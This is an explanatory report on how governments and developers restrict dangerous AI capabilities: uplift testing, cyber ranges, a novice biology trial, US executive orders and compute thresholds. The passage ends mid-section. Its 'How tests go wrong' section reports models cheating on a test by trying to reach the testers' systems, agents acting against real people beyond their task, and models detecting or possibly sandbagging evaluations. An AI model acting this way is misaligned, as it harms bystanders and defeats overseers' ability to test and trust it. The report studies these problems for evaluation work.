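# How governments limit access to dangerous AI capabilities: weapons and malware uplift, supervision of developers, and consumer harms

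## What governments are trying to limit, and at which points they can act

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can help people write malicious software, and some may be able to help people build biological or chemical weapons. Several governments have begun to limit who may use those abilities and to supervise the companies that develop the models. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from drafting letters to programming to answering chemistry questions, so its dangerous abilities come in the same product as its ordinary ones. Policy has moved fastest in the United States. President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed an order under which developers can give federal agencies early access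 to their most capable models.

### How people reach a frontier model

Most people use a frontier model through a website or phone app, while the model itself runs in a data centre operated by the developer or a cloud company. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API) instead, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. One model may be available through several such channels. When the developer Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, those organisations could still use it through Anthropic's own API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

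Requests sent through an app or an API pass through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so these companies can refuse a request, record it or close the user's account. They lose that control when someone downloads the model and runs it independently. Some developers make this possible by publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. These models are called open-weight models.

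### Uplift and misuse

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines it more loosely, as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Suppose someone with no laboratory training wants to grow a dangerous virus. A model that repeats an encyclopaedia entry teaches that person something, which is uplift by the looser definition but almost none by the first, because a search engine would have done the same. A model that works out why the person's attempts keep failing, as an experienced supervisor would, gives a great deal of uplift.

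How much help of this kind models give is hard to establish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The added safeguards therefore do not establish that the models could give such help.

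The evidence is firmer for malware, which is software made to damage, lock or spy on other people's computers. A person who cannot program might ask a model for software that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. If the software works, the uplift is the full gap between that person's skill and a programmer's. Sellers on underground markets already offer ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Skilled attackers also gain, mainly in speed and scale. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) against roughly 30 targets, and the agents did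 most of the tactical work.

The virus and the hospital are both examples of misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. A model that causes harm nobody asked for is a separate problem. Uplift also has legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher may need the same laboratory advice as a would-be poisoner, and a program's maintainers want to know about the same flaws as an intruder does. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) reports that Bengio and colleagues concluded it is difficult to restrict harmful uses in cybersecurity without slowing defenders. Removing a capability from a model would take it from defenders too, so much of the policy that follows is about who gets a capability, when, and on what conditions.

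### Where a limit can apply

A limit can apply at five points in a model's life: training, review before release, the choice of first users, everyday use, and withdrawal.

The developer controls training. Its staff choose the data the model learns from and can train it to decline dangerous requests. US agencies have almost no say at this stage. Under the June 2026 order, a developer may ask during development whether a model's hacking ability will bring it under the order, but nobody can require the developer to ask.

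Officials can test a model before release only if its developer gives them access, and the US government has relied on voluntary agreements to get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the tests and left out other frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched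 in June 2026.

The developer also chooses a model's first users, and can let a few organisations work with the model while withholding it from the public. The US term for these organisations is "trusted partners", and the June order provides for developers and federal agencies to select them together. Anthropic has since built its own standing system, through which security professionals could apply from October 2026 for one of three tiers of access, depending on their work.

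Once a model is in use, the developer relies on refusals and monitoring. In a refusal, the model declines to answer or a separate filter blocks the answer. Monitoring means keeping and examining records of what users ask. Users try to get round these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model answers what it should refuse. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half of the time. Developers have responded by combining several imperfect safeguards, a strategy that engineers call defence in depth. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 included keeping customers' data for 30 days so that staff could study jailbreaks, a measure the company admitted was bad for its relations with customers. At this point, government deals less with the model than with the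 person using it. In the June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

A developer that hosts its own model can, technically, withdraw it easily. Fable 5 was the first model of Mythos's class that ordinary customers could use, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. On 12 June 2026, days after its launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked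 Export Controls* (2026). Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because other people already have copies on their own machines.

Officials who act before a model's release can prevent the first misuse, but they have little more than test results to go on. Waiting lets them see how people actually use the model, but by then a shutdown may affect hundreds of millions of users, as Anthropic complained this one did.

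### The US agencies

Four US bodies recur in this field:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June 2026 order its director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory.
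- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities.
- The Commerce Department contains NIST, and therefore CAISI. It also administers export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive technology, and it used them against Fable 5.

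The balance among the four shifted in 2026. CAISI had been the developers' usual testing partner, but the June order put the NSA in charge of the threshold for hacking ability and gave NIST only a consulting role. By August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and one of its senior officials said it wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

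CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre's role has changed less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, which closely matches the description that SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, relayed at the time of the 2025 renaming. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported in October that the Director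 of National Intelligence would lead a newer group above the agencies, whose members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary.

### From the 2023 order to the 2026 order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order covered safety tests by developers and reports on models that might have military uses. Some of it was binding. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* described mandatory information-sharing with the federal government, which technology groups threatened to challenge. Trump made a challenge unnecessary by rescinding the order on 20 January 2025. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".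 The testing centre remained, with voluntary agreements in place of obligations.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public a draft announcement of a new model, Mythos, which it described as far ahead of any other in hacking ability. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell by between 5% and 11%, Nolan reported. On 7 April Anthropic confirmed that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for strong security. Anthropic said it was holding the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and because it wanted defenders to repair important software before other developers, perhaps less careful ones, reached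 the same level. It therefore gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also privately warned senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely in 2026.

Within weeks the White House was drafting an order on government access to new models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the delay to concern that the order might shrink the American lead over China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cited people with knowledge of the plans who said several chief executives could not attend, while NOTUS traced the decision to David Sacks,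 Trump's former adviser on AI, who had raised concerns about the effect on industry. The later changes to the text fit the concern about industry better than the scheduling explanation. The May draft reportedly allowed for up to 90 days of government access before release, and the version Trump signed on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409, allowed for 30. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the rest of the design, including classified review, remained intact.

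### Why the administration changed course

Trump's officials had objected to AI rules because rules slow companies down. Mythos was a different kind of problem, because a private company now held a tool that could find ways into the systems on which government, banks and hospitals depend. The same tool was the best means of finding those weaknesses first, so early access helped the government defend itself, whatever its officials thought of regulation. Keeping a distance from Anthropic had also become awkward. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" only about two months earlier, but by spring the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

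Anthropic's restraint was not enough either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, so the next company to reach that level might simply release its model. The large American developers were willing to cooperate. People inside them told Axios that they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders faster, and that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid harsher measures. Competition with China was the reason Trump gave for his doubts in May, but it was also a reason to repair American networks before a rival had a comparable model.

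Observers disagree about how large a change this was. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity, since the government was still relying mainly on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and powers that agencies already had. The Congressional Research Service is more accurate about the order's legal form, because the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Cameron is right about the subject matter, because an administration that had dismissed AI safety now treated these issues as its responsibility. The Congressional Research Service described a move from "safety", which under Biden included how well a model's behaviour matches human values, to "security", which is about threats such as cyberattacks.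 That distinction allowed Trump to sign the order without disowning the repeal. The White House's fact sheet on the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still listed the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies among Trump's achievements.

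## Testing whether a model gives dangerous help

Before officials restrict a model, they need evidence of how much it would help someone do harm. The four main ways to get it, from least to most expensive, are question sets, automated hacking tasks, expert red-teaming, and randomised trials in which some people have a model and others do not. Only the trials directly measure how much a model helps, but they take months, and under the June 2026 order the US government gets a new model at most 30 days before its first outside users do. Most decisions therefore rest on the other three.

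### The kinds of test

To test a model with a question set, testers write questions with known answers, put them to the model and count the correct replies. They can easily repeat the test on every new model, and frontier models already outscore human experts on some of the biology sets. One weakness, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is that experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. A high score therefore shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could get it from the model and use it in a laboratory.

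Automated tasks are more practical. In a small one, the model gets a program with a known flaw and has to write an attack that exploits it. A larger version is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must break into and move through without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose automated tests early on, partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release, according to a speaker from the institute in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Although the simulated networks often have nobody defending them, these tests come closer to real harm than biology questions do, because a model can carry out a computer attack by itself, whereas a person has to physically grow a virus.

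In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. A virologist might spend several days asking a model for help with a dangerous project, then judge how accurate the answers were and how much time they would have saved. The red-teamers who tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch were testing the safeguards themselves. Testers who want to find out what a model can do often switch the safeguards off. An expert can follow up a vague answer, which an automatic marking scheme cannot do. But the result depends heavily on which experts took part, and an expert may find it hard to judge how a beginner would have understood the same answer.

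In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare what they achieve. The random assignment means that a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model and not from the people. Most public trials in biology have asked people to write plans or find information on a screen. Trials with real laboratory work are rare, and the earlier ones were short or had at most ten participants.

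### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any current frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers turned off. The internet group had search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of.

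The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instructor. They knew the goal of each task but had no written procedure, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code, though the researchers kept the tasks separate and used only harmless materials.

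The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This means the data are reasonably compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

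Other results suggested a possible benefit from AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most notably cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about 6 times in 100 (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5-in-100 threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This last result is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, and because people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave.

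Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The models seem to have helped beginners get started and go further, but did not detectably increase the number who finished.

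The participants' records suggest some reasons. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to copy from a video than from text. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter ones.

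### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group because they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and with so few successes, chance can hide a large effect.

With 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the true success rate with AI would have to be about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That is roughly 15 successes in the AI group against five in the other. Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation for smaller effects. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a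 tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is poor evidence against a doubling of their success rate. An increase that large would matter to anyone planning for a rare but catastrophic attack.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The AI group began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last part of the trial. Wrong DNA sequences held those participants back, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools already make fewer such errors. People are also getting more practice with AI models, so the novices of 2026 may be better at extracting useful help. Other obstacles have changed less, since a beginner still needs steady hands and sterile technique, and a real attacker would have to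 obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, so even a well-run trial's results cover models that developers have already begun to replace.

### Official tests of hacking ability

Government institutes can test hacking skills much faster than laboratory skills. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research on more than 30 frontier systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. In 2026 the institute had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled in 4.7 months, much faster than it expected.

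One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. That summer AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same range. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish its weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished in six and seven attempts out of ten.

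The gap was wider on 41 tasks that required the model to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any program on the target. The best models achieved this in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards against such requests to measure the models' full ability.

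AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that advises organisations on defending their networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve of its runs, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median cost per success was $168, which most criminals could afford.

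AISI had again turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The range also had no security staff to notice an intruder, no cloud systems and no real users. AISI accidentally gave the models extra access to the internal network at the start, though no passwords. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. It expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the progress of frontier models as a change in the risk for all organisations.

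### What attackers have done with AI

A cyber range shows what a model can do when a tester tells it to attack. Evidence of what criminals do comes from their victims, and for much of 2026 it lagged behind the test results. Software makers issued record numbers of fixes over the summer, but Martin (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

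On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had combined software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. But every weakness they exploited was already familiar, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. They were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. Basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

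Even a familiar attack can involve uplift, because a person who can easily search thousands of networks will achieve more than one who has to pick a few. Earlier that month, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale that was once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicted gains in speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in attackers' goals.

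The NCSC found that many of the attackers were using open-weight models, which controls on new frontier models do not reach. Developers can partly control resold access by looking for the accounts that resellers use and closing them. The better reason to limit a new frontier model is that defenders need time for repairs, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. AISI's work suggests that defenders have four to six months before open-weight models catch up.

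Developers keep their own records of misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* summarised Anthropic's data on 832 accounts. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to move around inside networks they had already entered. The figures don't measure how much damage these users did, and they cover only Anthropic's models. Careful attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being monitored. None of this evidence has a comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

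### How a test result becomes a decision

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release takes more than a test score, because someone has to decide what level of ability matters and then judge whether the model has reached it. Large developers set these levels in their safety frameworks, the written rules for which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

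The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change in its definition, which had referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the later version, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model might save a team of experts years of work and still be unable to replace the best specialists.

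Anthropic can release a model that has reached the lower threshold if it adds protections. Claude Opus 4 was among the models released with added safeguards in 2025 because their developers could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic had tested it with knowledge questions, virology tasks, expert red-teaming and trials with people, according to its *System card* (2025). Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial used Opus 4 among other models, and the number who completed the core tasks did not rise significantly. The trial could easily have missed a doubling in that number, so the result does not prove Anthropic wrong. The case shows that a developer may reasonably take precautions well before anyone has measured the uplift.

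The decisions became harder as models improved. Mythos Preview scored so well on many of the tests that they could no longer distinguish levels of ability. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, describes how the company had to rely on judgement instead. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold, because the model could save even experts a good deal of time. It later treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic says it had judged the uplift from the earlier, less capable Claude Sonnet 5 to be limited, but it released Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5.

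In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic again treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more powerful Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because if a model has already reached the top of the available tests, its successor could be slightly or vastly more capable and get much the same score.

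Anthropic wrote both thresholds, ran many of the tests and made the final decision about a product it wanted to sell. It has published enough for outsiders to see where it used judgement, but they cannot easily repeat the work.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

In the US, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, of hacking ability to identify covered frontier models.

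There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. If they were public, they could end up in models' training data, and a high score might then reflect memory instead of skill. A developer that wanted to avoid the order could train its model to do badly on those tasks. Publishing realistic tasks might also reveal unrepaired flaws or methods that the NSA itself uses.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. Outsiders cannot check whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the testers gave each model enough time and suitable tools, or whether every developer faced the same standard. Readers of AISI's account of Zero Energy could see that the network had no defenders and that the models began with too much access. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without anyone outside government finding out.

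The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes having federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The proposal would add time and expense. It would also solve only part of the problem, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and so would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

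The NSA could also publish more about its testing without revealing any of the tasks, including how many times it runs each test, whether it turns safeguards off, how it chooses the threshold and how often its testers disagree. Outside researchers could then look for faults in the method, and attackers would not learn how to break into a network.

### How tests go wrong

Tests now saturate quickly, meaning that the best models soon score at or near the top. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). A saturated test can still show that a weaker model has caught up, as The Last Ones did with Kimi K3, but it cannot measure how far the leading models' abilities exceed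 what it tests.

A test can also underestimate a model. Getting a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, requires clear instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. Testers who do this badly may mistake their own failure for the model's. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was available to them, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark. A government tester may have a few weeks to test a model, while a determined attacker may have months to find a better approach.

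Some models cheat on tests, which can inflate their scores. AISI found one case in a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Testers who look only at final scores can mistake cheating for the skill they meant to measure, so they also have to examine how a model reached its answer.

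Testing can itself put people at risk. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had used their internet access during a hacking test to act against real people, beyond anything their task required. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its work. AISI had by then tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the safer tests may be less realistic.

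Testers also have to account for models that detect a test, because such models may give the answers testers want and behave differently with ordinary users. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an AISI test in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

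The 96% figure measures suspicion, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour. The figure also comes from a test of conduct, not of the ability to help with weapons or malware. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly and so appear safer than it is. That possibility would make a low score much less reassuring, but a high score would still be informative because a model cannot easily fake a successful attack on a well-designed cyber range. Inconsistent data or unnatural software responses may reveal a test, so testers can make their simulations more realistic. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, which gives it evidence beyond formal tests.

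## Deciding which models and companies a rule covers

Officials often have to decide which models and companies a rule covers before anyone has tested the models. They have used four criteria: the computing power used to train a model, the model's measured abilities, the developer's revenue, and whether the developer publishes the weights. Most rules combine two or more of these because each on its own would miss some dangerous models.

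### The thresholds now in use

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), or SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model by the computing power, or compute, used to train it. The term covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The total includes later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts at tasks, which strengthens whatever worked). Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

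New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue figures. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, so a hospital that offers patients a chatbot has no duties under the act.

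The European Union's AI Act sets lower compute thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they are 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and 10^25 for those with "systemic risk", whose developers have heavier duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of "the most advanced models". The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes that standard as deliberately broad because it is expected to change.

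The US federal framework of August 2026 has no published text. It lets developers offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. Officials went through it with AI companies at the White House on 4 August. According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national-security risks. The accounts include no compute or revenue figure.

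| Rule | Compute | Capability | Revenue | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No test | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | No test | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Covered |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | More than 10^25 operations | Commission can add models that match the most advanced | No line | Covered |
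| US federal framework | None reported | State-of-the-art, with national-security risk; neither term defined | None reported | Excluded |

### Working out a model's training compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple it is to decide who is covered, and whether outsiders can check. A definition based on compute is simple to apply in advance. A developer has to book chips before training, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody knows yet what the finished model will be able to do. Compute is harder for outsiders to check, because developers often keep the details of training private.

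An annex to guidelines from the European Commission (2025) covers two ways to estimate compute. In a hardware-based estimate, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and running time. An architecture-based estimate starts from the design of the model and the amount of training data. The usual shortcut is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, with about two while the model makes a prediction and about four more while the training program works out how to correct it.

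Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations (6 × parameters × tokens). That is 20% above the threshold in California and New York and 12 times the EU's. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just below the state threshold, though the model would probably be almost as capable.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, has about 3 trillion parameters, but only about 104 billion are active, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If Moonshot had trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, slightly above the EU's threshold but only an eighth of California's. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would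 have taken 160 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, perhaps a great deal. Even so, one of the strongest open-weight models could plausibly fall outside both state laws.

### Dangerous models below the line

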